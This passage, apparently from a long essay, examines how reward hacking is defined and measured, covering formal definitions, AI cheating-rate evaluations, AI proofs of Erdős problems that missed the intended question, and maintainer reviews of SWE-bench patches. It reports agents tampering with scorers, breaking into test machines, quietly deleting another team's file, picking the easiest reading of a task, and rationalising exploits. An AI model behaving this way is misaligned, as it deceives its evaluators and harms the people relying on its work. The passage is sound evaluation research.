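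Where a line from one set crosses a line from the other, they form a wedge in which the proxy's return is higher than at the crossing and the true return is lower. For example, a policy with 5 speed-ups and 5 tidyings has a return of 5 on both measures. A policy with 6 speed-ups and 3.8 tidyings lies in the wedge, with a proxy return of 5.12 and a true return of 4.9. Making the two slopes more similar narrows the wedge but does not close it. An agent that can adjust its probabilities by any amount can reach every point near its present one, including some in the wedge.

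A finite list of policies, by contrast, gives only scattered points, which may all lie outside the wedge. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list with some variety in its visit counts, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not have the same effect, because they still fill a region of the map.

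Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It covers any disagreement, however small, and includes policies that training would never find. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank that policy badly. A reward may also be hackable without leading to hacking in practice.

The definition is also symmetric. Exchanging the two reward functions changes nothing, so it does not identify either as the true one. By the theorem, a reward with a weight of 0.5 on speed is hackable relative to one with a weight of 0.51, although the maintainers would accept either. The objection is right to the extent that, without some reason to call one of the rewards true, the definition establishes only that two scores disagree.

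### Hacking as a fall from earlier behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* offers a definition closer to ordinary usage, based on two requirements. The definition should distinguish a reasonable proxy from an unrelated score, because optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would also make things worse, and nobody would call that hacking. It should also specify how bad the result has to be, since a mediocre outcome is not necessarily a hack.

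The definition meets both requirements with a *base policy*, such as the way people drive now. A proxy is reasonable if its rewards correlate positively with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But automated cars might raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway, an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). In the calendar library, the base policy could be the maintainers' own patches, which are usually better when they pass more tests.

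The definition is also useful in practice, because the paper proves that subtracting a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

The true reward still appears twice in this definition. Calculating the correlation requires a true score for everything the base policy does. Deciding whether the new policy is worse than the old one requires much less, and the maintainers could often do it without a score.

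*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea to a single training update. An update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward R and lowers it under the intended reward R*. Skalse and colleagues use the same two inequalities, but apply them to every change that training could make rather than to one that it does make.

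In one test environment, an agent should push a box up, but a faulty cell also gives the agent 5 points each time it steps there. In one version, the agent scores highest by collecting these points while pushing the box down. In another, it can collect them and still push the box up. The signal has the same fault in both versions, but only the first involves hacking.

To prevent hacking, Opryshko and colleagues forecast the result of training with and without each new experience, and discard the experience if including it makes the result worse. They use a learned model to judge which result is worse. This model has to start from examples without hacking, because otherwise it could not distinguish hacking from progress. For the grid tasks, the researchers produced these examples by removing the opportunity to hack, so they had to know what hacking was before the method could detect it. They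 had also written the intended reward themselves, although it is hidden from the agent.

A model that treats the true reward as uncertain also assumes that one exists. Marklund and colleagues represent it as a random variable because the agent doesn't know the designer's preferences, but the designer in their model still has one definite reward function.

### A set of acceptable objectives

A sceptic could keep the structure of these definitions but replace the one true reward with a set of acceptable objectives. A policy change would then count as hacking if it raised the proxy's return and lowered the return under every objective in the set. None of the papers above proposes weakening the definitions in this way, and the idea needs checking on an example.

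As before, plan A scores 8 for speed and 3 for clarity, plan B scores 4 and 7, and plan C scores 9 and 0. An objective is acceptable if its weight on speed is from 0.3 to 0.7. In this example, the proxy measures only speed. Each plan's total changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Change | Proxy | Total at a weight of 0.3 | Total at a weight of 0.7 | Verdict |
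|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 8 to 9 | 4.5 to 2.7 | 6.5 to 6.3 | Hacking |
| B to A | 4 to 8 | 6.1 to 4.5 | 4.9 to 6.5 | Undecided |
| B to C | 4 to 9 | 6.1 to 2.7 | 4.9 to 6.3 | Undecided |

The test correctly counts the change from A to C as hacking and leaves the choice between A and B open. It handles the change from B to C less well. That change doesn't count as hacking, because C is better than B at a weight of 0.7. But C is worse than A under every acceptable objective, so an agent that chose C when it could have chosen A has chosen badly.

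The test is much less strict than the original definition. A proxy that belongs to the set always passes, because raising it raises a member of the set. Any sum of members with positive weights also passes, because a sum cannot rise while all its terms fall. A reward with a weight of 0.5 on speed is therefore safe by this standard, but one with a weight of 0.8 is not. Gaining 1 point of speed while losing 3 points of clarity would raise that second proxy by 0.2, but would lower the total by 0.2 at a weight of 0.7 and by 1.8 at a weight of 0.3.

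The test uses only judgements that hold under every objective in the set, so no objective in it has to be the correct one. This answers the possible objection that the sceptic has merely replaced one true objective with many. Someone who believes in a true objective can also use the test. If that objective is in the set, anything the test classifies as hacking lowers the true return, though the test will miss some cases.

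Applying the test to one update at a time can miss hacking that appears only over several updates. Suppose the proxy is the number of tests passed, and each of two updates gains one more test. The agent's patches start at 6 for speed and 6 for clarity, move to 8 and 3, and end at 3 and 7. The first update raises the total if speed has a weight of 0.7 and lowers it if speed has a weight of 0.3, and the second does the reverse. Neither update lowers the total at every weight, so neither counts as hacking. Over both updates, though, the total falls from 6 to 5.8 at a weight of 0.3 and from 6 to 4.2 at 0.7, and it falls at every weight in between. With a single reward, an overall fall would have to include a fall in at least one update. Anyone who uses a set of rewards should therefore also compare the final policy with a fixed starting point, as *Correlated Proxies* does.

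The patch that returns a date for 45 January counts as reward hacking under this criterion, because no acceptable ranking favours it over a patch that returns an error. The criterion doesn't settle whether an agent is reward hacking when it changes its answer to 31 March to pass a test case that expects that date, because at least one acceptable ranking supports the change.

A set can also be too broad. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three maintainers, want different dates, so every switch from one option to another pleases one of them, and nothing the agent does about the date could be hacking. If the set includes an objective that values only passing the tests, no way of passing them could be hacking either. Whether a behavior counts as hacking therefore depends on who chooses the set and when.

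### Intentions fixed in advance

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, because a person's "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the person would have endorsed. Once people know what went wrong, they can describe almost any harm as unintended. "Misalignment" then becomes an explanation for every failure, and no observation could count against it.

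Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The invention would have suited people's intentions at the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging the system by consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann concludes that we should assess alignment against intentions or other targets that people fixed beforehand.

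The argument applies directly to a set of acceptable objectives. Suppose the maintainers leave the monthly series unspecified, the agent chooses 31 March, and a customer's bills go wrong. Unless the set was fixed in advance, the maintainers could now drop every objective that favours 31 March and accuse the agent of hacking.

It also creates a difficulty, because reward hacks are often surprises. Nobody thought of 45 January before the patch appeared, so the patch would not be a hack if only failures listed beforehand could count. Courts don't need a list of forbidden acts to judge negligence, because they can ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The maintainers could similarly set a general standard, such as "invalid input must produce an error", and show the patch to people who don't know what happened afterwards. If these people disagree about whether the patch meets the standard,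 the standard probably did not settle the case.

Surprise alone is not evidence of hacking. Dharna and colleagues describe Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, which Go players learn to play only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and experts now study it. The same collection includes an agent that appeared to succeed in a video game by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations within it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same optimisation process produces both brilliant discoveries and exploits. The rules of Go defined a win before the match, so people could admire Move 37 without revising the aim of the game.

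### How people agree about cheating

Evaluators now measure how often AI agents cheat, and they do it without writing down a complete objective for each task. The security company Gray Swan (2026), whose test puts agents in 25 scenarios, describes reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get good results without completing the intended task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the behaviour that counts: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

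In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to rebuild software from scratch. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not file a report. We can condemn this without knowing how to weigh disk space against faster builds. It is hard to think of an acceptable objective that would rank quietly deleting a colleague's file above leaving it alone and explaining why.

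Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's figures for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. According to the company's own explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the target rate is very close to zero. That target makes sense for clear cases, but nobody could set a similar one for how often an agent should choose plan A over plan B.

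*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating using rules instead of objectives. A model cheats if it takes a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. For example, AISI's cybersecurity tests ask an agent to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The agent is supposed to break into the target, but it is cheating if it breaks into the machine that runs the test. Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time.

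Rules can prohibit behaviour that the test based on acceptable objectives would miss. Suppose an agent finds a published fix for the calendar library and copies it. The maintainers may be delighted because the patch is fast, clear and correct, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether the agent could write such a patch still doesn't know. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly counts a solution as contaminated if the agent used information beyond what the evaluators intended and what a realistic setting would provide. Copying a published fix can therefore be cheating in an evaluation even if it would be good practice at work. A set of objectives can reflect this difference only if the objectives in it depend on how the agent reached a result as well as on the result itself.

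Agents often do not describe their behaviour as cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models called the attempts wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood what the rules permitted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit written rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model's explanation is weak evidence that its action was acceptable, but if a rule can be honestly misunderstood, the evaluators may have specified less in advance than they thought.

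Evaluators can also reduce disagreement by choosing clear cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted detectable hacks in ordinary computing tasks, because human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a language-model judge was very good at detecting hacking in unambiguous cases, but this doesn't show how well it would do in ambiguous ones. *CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives agents assignments that make clear they are expected to work honestly, along with opportunities to cheat. High agreement on such cases is good evidence that clear cheating exists, but not that the verdicts rest on a complete objective, because the designers left out the cases in which people would need one.

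The choice of cases also affects the rates. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% on CheatBench. Neither figure measures how far the model is from a true objective. *CheatBench* warns that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities planted in the benchmark. Gray Swan sensibly withholds its scenarios so they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether they would call the same behaviour cheating.

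## Whether an exact statement fixes the task: AI and the Erdős problems

Evaluators agree about cheating most easily when they have chosen clear cases, and mathematics should supply the clearest. Nearly all mathematicians accept the same axioms and rules of deduction, and they can often state a conjecture in one sentence with every term defined. If a written statement ever matches the intended problem, it should do so in mathematics.

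The best evidence comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them in papers and letters before his death in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Some statements on the list were therefore already Bloom's interpretations when AI systems first read them.

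### Seven hundred open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by Google DeepMind. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary mathematical prose. 212 answers passed this check as possibly correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

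| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 |
| Valid answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, 63 of 200 answers (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the intended problem. The other 50, nearly four in five of the correct answers, addressed a question Erdős had not meant to ask. The individual verdicts may be somewhat noisy, since most graders were not specialists in the relevant areas and they prioritized speed over care in the first round.

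In five of the 13 successes, the AI found a solution that was already in print, and in four more, the problem turned out to have been solved earlier. The other four results appeared to be new, though two of them answered only one part of a multi-part problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of these four amounted to a research paper by itself.

These figures are a poor guide to what AI can prove now. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then collected 68 of the most difficult and interesting conjectures that were still open in August, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of them, including one from 1931. The December study is still useful here because the team recorded how often a valid proof did not solve the intended problem and looked into why.

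### How a valid proof can miss the question

Most of the trouble came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for two ways of combining functions f and g on the whole numbers. At the number 6, additive convolution adds up f(a)g(b) over pairs (a, b) whose sum is 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. In other cases the problem was too easy because the website's version contained a copying error or left out a condition, or because Erdős had left one out in the original paper.

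A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), reports that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that nobody intended it. The paper compares this tendency to reward hacking. The comparison fits the obvious misreadings, but it is unfair in the case where Aletheia had to guess which convolution the website's wording referred to.

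The proportion of misses probably also overstates how often Aletheia misread a question, because filtering answers for validity discards failed attempts at the intended problem but keeps proofs of trivial misreadings. Suppose an agent reads 80 of 100 questions as intended and reads the other 20 in a way that makes them trivial. If it proves 5 of the 80 and all of the 20, then 20 of its 25 valid proofs (80%) miss the intended problem, although it misread only 20% of the questions.

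The same wording can lead to different readings. In February 2026 the team tested two versions of Aletheia on ten problems from mathematicians' own research, copying the problem statements verbatim. On the fifth problem, one version gave a correct answer and the other misinterpreted the question.

### Problem 75: an accurate copy of a mistake

Problem 75 is about graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points match. The problem asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than the number of whole numbers, but whose finite parts are all easy to colour. More exactly, for any ε above 0, every sufficiently large finite set of n points must include more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

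Aletheia found a valid answer using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours, but in which any part that needs k ≥ 3 colours has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A part with 65,536 points, which is 2^(2⁴), therefore needs at most 7 colours, so at least 9,363 of its points share a colour, and no two of those are joined. As the number of points n grows, the number of colours needed grows so slowly that, for any ε > 0, the most common colour eventually covers more than n^(1−ε) points.

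The proof was correct and the result was not trivial, so nothing looked suspicious. Feng and colleagues then consulted outside experts and learned that the website's problem was not the intended one. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. He had stated it correctly in another 1995 paper and in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi.

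The missing condition limits the size of the graph to ℵ₁ points. Its importance is clearest in a stronger version of the problem, which requires the unjoined points to be a fixed fraction of n. A different Google DeepMind model answered this version, with a repair by the researchers, who added an assumption called the continuum hypothesis. Each point of the model's graph is a pair (x, y) of members of an ordered set, with x before y. Lines join pairs of the form (x, y) and (y, z). Given any n of these points, we can toss a coin for each member of the ordered set that appears in them, and keep the pairs whose first member came up heads and second came up tails. No two kept pairs are joined, because the member they shared would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so some outcome of the tosses keeps at least n/4 of them.

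But the graph can need ℵ₁ colours only if it is larger than ℵ₁. A lemma in the same proof shows that a graph built this way from only ℵ₁ members needs no more colours than there are whole numbers. The answer therefore depends on using a larger graph, which the intended problem rules out.

Comparing the website with its source would not have exposed the error in problem 75, since the two agreed. The misstatement in problem 918 was easier to spot. According to Open-access mathematical research insights, a website that reproduces Bloom's entries, Erdős once asked for a graph where every part of a certain infinite size needs exactly ℵ₀ colours, ℵ₀ being the number of whole numbers. No such graph exists, because a part can leave out all the lines and then needs only one colour. Readers could tell that something was wrong, as they could not with problem 75, and found a sensible version in another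 paper.

Problem 75 is weak evidence against the idea that every task has a true objective, because an exact intended statement existed. Erdős had published it twice, and specialists knew it. The case supports the weaker claim that a written objective may not capture the intended problem, even when its writer knows better than anyone what was meant.

### Problem 728: finding the question before the answer

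Problem 728 concerns factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The question is how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. For example, n = 10, a = 6 and b = 5 meet this condition, because 6! × 5! = 86,400 goes into 10! × 1! = 3,628,800 exactly 42 times. Here a + b exceeds n by 1.

Without further conditions, the problem is trivial. If a and b both equal n, each product is n! × n!, so one divides the other, and the excess is n. Erdős almost certainly did not intend this solution, but his wording left the intended problem unclear.

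*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how the website's users dealt with this. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced a proof of one version. GPT-5.2 Pro had devised the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into a proof that a computer could check. The users discussed what Erdős had wanted and agreed to treat the proof as a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version the users had identified as the real problem, and a day later Aristotle produced a checked proof of it.

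In the final version, a and b must both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for some ε between 0 and ½, which excludes a = b = n. The theorem is that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have an excess between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

Both of Barreto's proofs passed the computer's check. The users changed their verdict from partial to complete because the second proved a different statement, not because it had fewer mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in a library of formal statements, comments that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended", though nobody can ask Erdős to confirm this. Taken literally, the question "how large?" still has no complete answer. The mathematician Terence Tao noticed that the same method gives an excess of up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually becomes larger than any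 multiple of log n.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The statement is also in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. This is about as reliable as a judging criterion can be, but the kernel can't check whether the statement expresses what it was supposed to. It would have accepted a Lean version of Aletheia's answer to problem 75 as the website worded the problem.

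*LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning mathematical papers into Lean proofs, cites Aletheia's 6.5% success rate and claims that a complete Lean proof closes the gap, which is only partly true. Lean would reject the 137 flawed answers, leaving 63 of the 200. It would also exclude many of the 50 misses if somebody had written the correct statement in Lean beforehand, because the agent could not then substitute one kind of convolution for another. *LeanMarathon* does start from a separate file of target statements, but checking a proof against a target can't reveal a mistake in the target. As Feng and colleagues point out, an expert still has to judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning.

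A later result supports them. Another Google DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine of them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, those nine statements cover seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. It settled only a variant of problem 138.

The answer to one part of problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set is the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to it as N grows. If that share never settles down, mathematicians use the upper density, which is the highest level it keeps returning to, or the lower density, which is the lowest. The agent disproved this part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open.

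Formal proof does settle a different kind of dispute, over how much detail a proof must give. Problem 1051 asks whether a certain infinite sum of fractions must be irrational if the denominators grow fast enough. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer. Four accepted it, but the fifth marked it incorrect because an important step cited "standard comparison theorems" without details. They still disagreed after debating it, so the team published the output of another run instead. Nobody disputed what the problem asked. A proof in Lean avoids this kind of disagreement because it has to spell out every step, and Barreto has since written the published solution in Lean.

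### Fixing the statement first

In more recent collections, more work goes into the statement before any system attempts a proof. When a problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. Of the 68 Lean statements, 50 came from an existing library. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom checked that each was faithful to the original problem. An AI system has to prove the statement or its negation, and a checking program rejects any submission that alters the statement or a definition it depends on.

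This leaves the agent almost no room to misread the question and makes Bloom responsible for interpreting it. The format also changes some of the questions. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but a system that can only prove or disprove statements cannot answer with a number, so the collection has three conjectures, one for each candidate.

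The library is called Formal Conjectures, and a paper about it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), classifies unfaithful statements by where the fault arose. The Lean translation may be wrong although the original is clear; the original may be accurate but omit a detail, such as a convention; or the original may differ from what its author intended, as in problem 75. The last fault is the hardest for a Lean expert without specialist knowledge to fix. The maintainers regularly run AI systems on the statements, and each run may solve a problem or prompt a revision of its wording. An agent's ability to find the easy reading is useful here, because an unexpectedly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

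*OEIS Open* (2026) reduces the risk by using 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. These generally involve only elementary operations, so there are fewer definitions to get wrong. An AI agent wrote the Lean statements. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain, which suggests that the questions easiest to state exactly may not be the ones mathematicians most want answered.

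### Working out what Erdős meant

When Erdős left gaps in a problem's statement, a well-informed reader could often work out the intended problem from its context. The conventions that Aletheia lacked were on Bloom's website, and the condition missing from problem 75 was in two other papers.

Neighbouring problems can also help show which reading was intended. The original text of Problem 401, another question about factorials, does not make clear whether a property has to hold for all large n. ChatGPT disproved the version that requires this and proved the version that Bloom had listed, so the right answer depended on the reading. According to the copy of Bloom's entry on Open-access mathematical research insights, comparison with problems 728 and 729 suggests that the listed version is the more likely one.

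Much of this reasoning assumes that Erdős would not have asked a trivial question. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend normative assumptions of this kind, and this one is usually sensible, but some of Erdős's questions were easy. Problem 397 has a simple counterexample and is a variant of a problem China used in 2012 to select its International Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues count Aletheia's answer to it among the 13 successes. A short proof may be a sign that someone has misread the problem, or only that no expert had tried it.

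In a few cases, the context supports more than one version of the question. Problem 654 takes n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle, and asks whether there must be a point whose distances to the others are nearly all different. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half the points on a horizontal line and half on a vertical one, with the points on each line in mirror-image pairs around the crossing. Each point is then equally far from both members of every pair on the other line, so it has fewer than ¾n different distances. This fully answers the question on the website. But Erdős had elsewhere asked a weaker question that also forbids three points on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that one was wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore classified the result as partial.

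Problems 654 and 741 give more support than problem 75 to someone who doubts that every task has a true objective. Erdős asked both versions of 654, so his papers don't single out either as the real problem. Someone who believes that every task has a true objective can reply that each version is exact, and that the uncertainty comes from giving several questions one number. That seems right about the mathematics. But Aletheia's task was to solve problem 654, and whether it had done so depended on which questions the graders decided to count.

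## Whether better judging closes the gap: code that passes its tests

Software repairs seldom start from a statement as exact as a mathematical conjecture, and evaluators mostly judge them by running tests. When the tests turn out to have gaps, the natural response is to look for a better judge, and for a software library the obvious candidates are its maintainers. If a good enough judge would eventually decide correctly in every case whether a repair solves the intended problem, then closing the gap between what the judge accepts and what was intended is only a matter of effort.

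### Maintainers review patches that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a fault that a user reported and a programmer later fixed. An AI agent gets the report and the old code. A grading program then runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen: those that the original fix made pass, and older ones that check whether anything else has broken. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three software developers checked each task for a clear description and appropriate tests.

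In March 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing these tests with the judgement of real maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 of the tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted a patch or asked for changes, as they would in their own projects, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written it. For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

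On average, the share of patches that maintainers would merge (add to the project) was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Across the three projects, it was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest.

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: the code was poor, the patch broke something else, or it did not fix the reported fault. The tests were never meant to check for poor code, such as code that is too long or ignores the project's conventions. Their main purpose is to check for the reported fault, so a better test could have caught a patch that left it in place.

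The mix of reasons for rejection varied from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5, but they also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly better than 3.7's, though many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

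METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore does not claim that these models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

The choice of judge also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR calculated the length of task, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes using the test results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks do not vary much in length.

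### The human patches that maintainers turned down

METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that human programmers had written for the same tasks and that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. On average, they judged these patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. Still, the rejection rate shows that a maintainer's decision is a noisy measure of what the project accepts.

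METR's adjustment divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 34/68, or 50%. Test pass rates need no adjustment because all the human patches pass, as expected, since the tests came from the same contributions as those patches.

The adjusted and unadjusted gaps together imply that about 58 of every 100 AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34, 24 fewer than 58. This correction is right if maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches and no unmergeable ones, because the 23 accepted patches would then be 68% of all the mergeable ones.

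But a judge who wrongly rejects patches may wrongly accept some too. Suppose the maintainers let through one unmergeable patch in ten. If m of the 58 patches are mergeable, then

0.68m + 0.1(58 − m) = 23,

so m is about 30 and the gap is 28 points instead of 24. To measure wrongful acceptance, METR would have needed a second control group, made up of patches known to be bad. The nearest thing it had was a set of 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. Maintainers accepted a patch for one of those issues, and METR treated this as the tests' mistake. It might have been the maintainer's.

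The adjustment also depends on the 68% acceptance rate for human patches being accurate. With only 47 patches, chance could have moved that figure by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 80%, about 29. The existence of a gap is much more certain than its size, because the gap would vanish only if maintainers accepted human patches about 40% of the time, which is how often they accepted AI patches that had passed the tests.

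Finally, the adjustment assumes that noise in the maintainers' judgments affects human and AI patches equally. Some maintainers may have recognised a patch that was already in their project, which would raise the 68%. Others may have applied today's conventions to code from years ago, which would lower it. METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same issue, and found no sign that they did.

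METR's evidence about progress is weaker. After adjustment, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among the four models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded from the acceptance rates that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year, but five models are too few to support that. The newest of them dates from September 2025, so the study can't show how large the gap is for current models.

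METR lists other limits of its study, which covered part of one benchmark and used one way of running the agents. The reported bugs were old, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they would normally use. Open-source projects may also change their standards as AI writes more of their code.

### Tests that reject good work

In its main comparison, METR assumed that a patch which fails the tests should fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found many exceptions. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description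 hadn't mentioned.

One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The original programmer's change included a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The description doesn't mention the name, so an agent that writes a good helper under another name fails before the tests check what the tool draws. Another task comes from a patch that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

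The faulty tasks amount to about 16% of the full benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If the engineers were right, 16% is a minimum, since they did not examine the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, because OpenAI deliberately chose ones that models often failed, where unfair tests were most likely.

Unfair tests, which fail patches that maintainers would accept, make METR's gap look larger than it is. If maintainers would have accepted one in ten of the patches that failed the tests, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 18, but the tests and the maintainers would disagree on more patches. The gap doesn't show this disagreement because it compares two averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a test that wrongly passes ten patches and wrongly fails ten others gives the right total number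 of passes but misjudges twenty patches.

A model can also pass an unfair test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible with the information given. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Someone who looked only at the score would have taken the pass as evidence of programming skill.

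OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three stages of human checking, one of them for the tests. But a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

This time, some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

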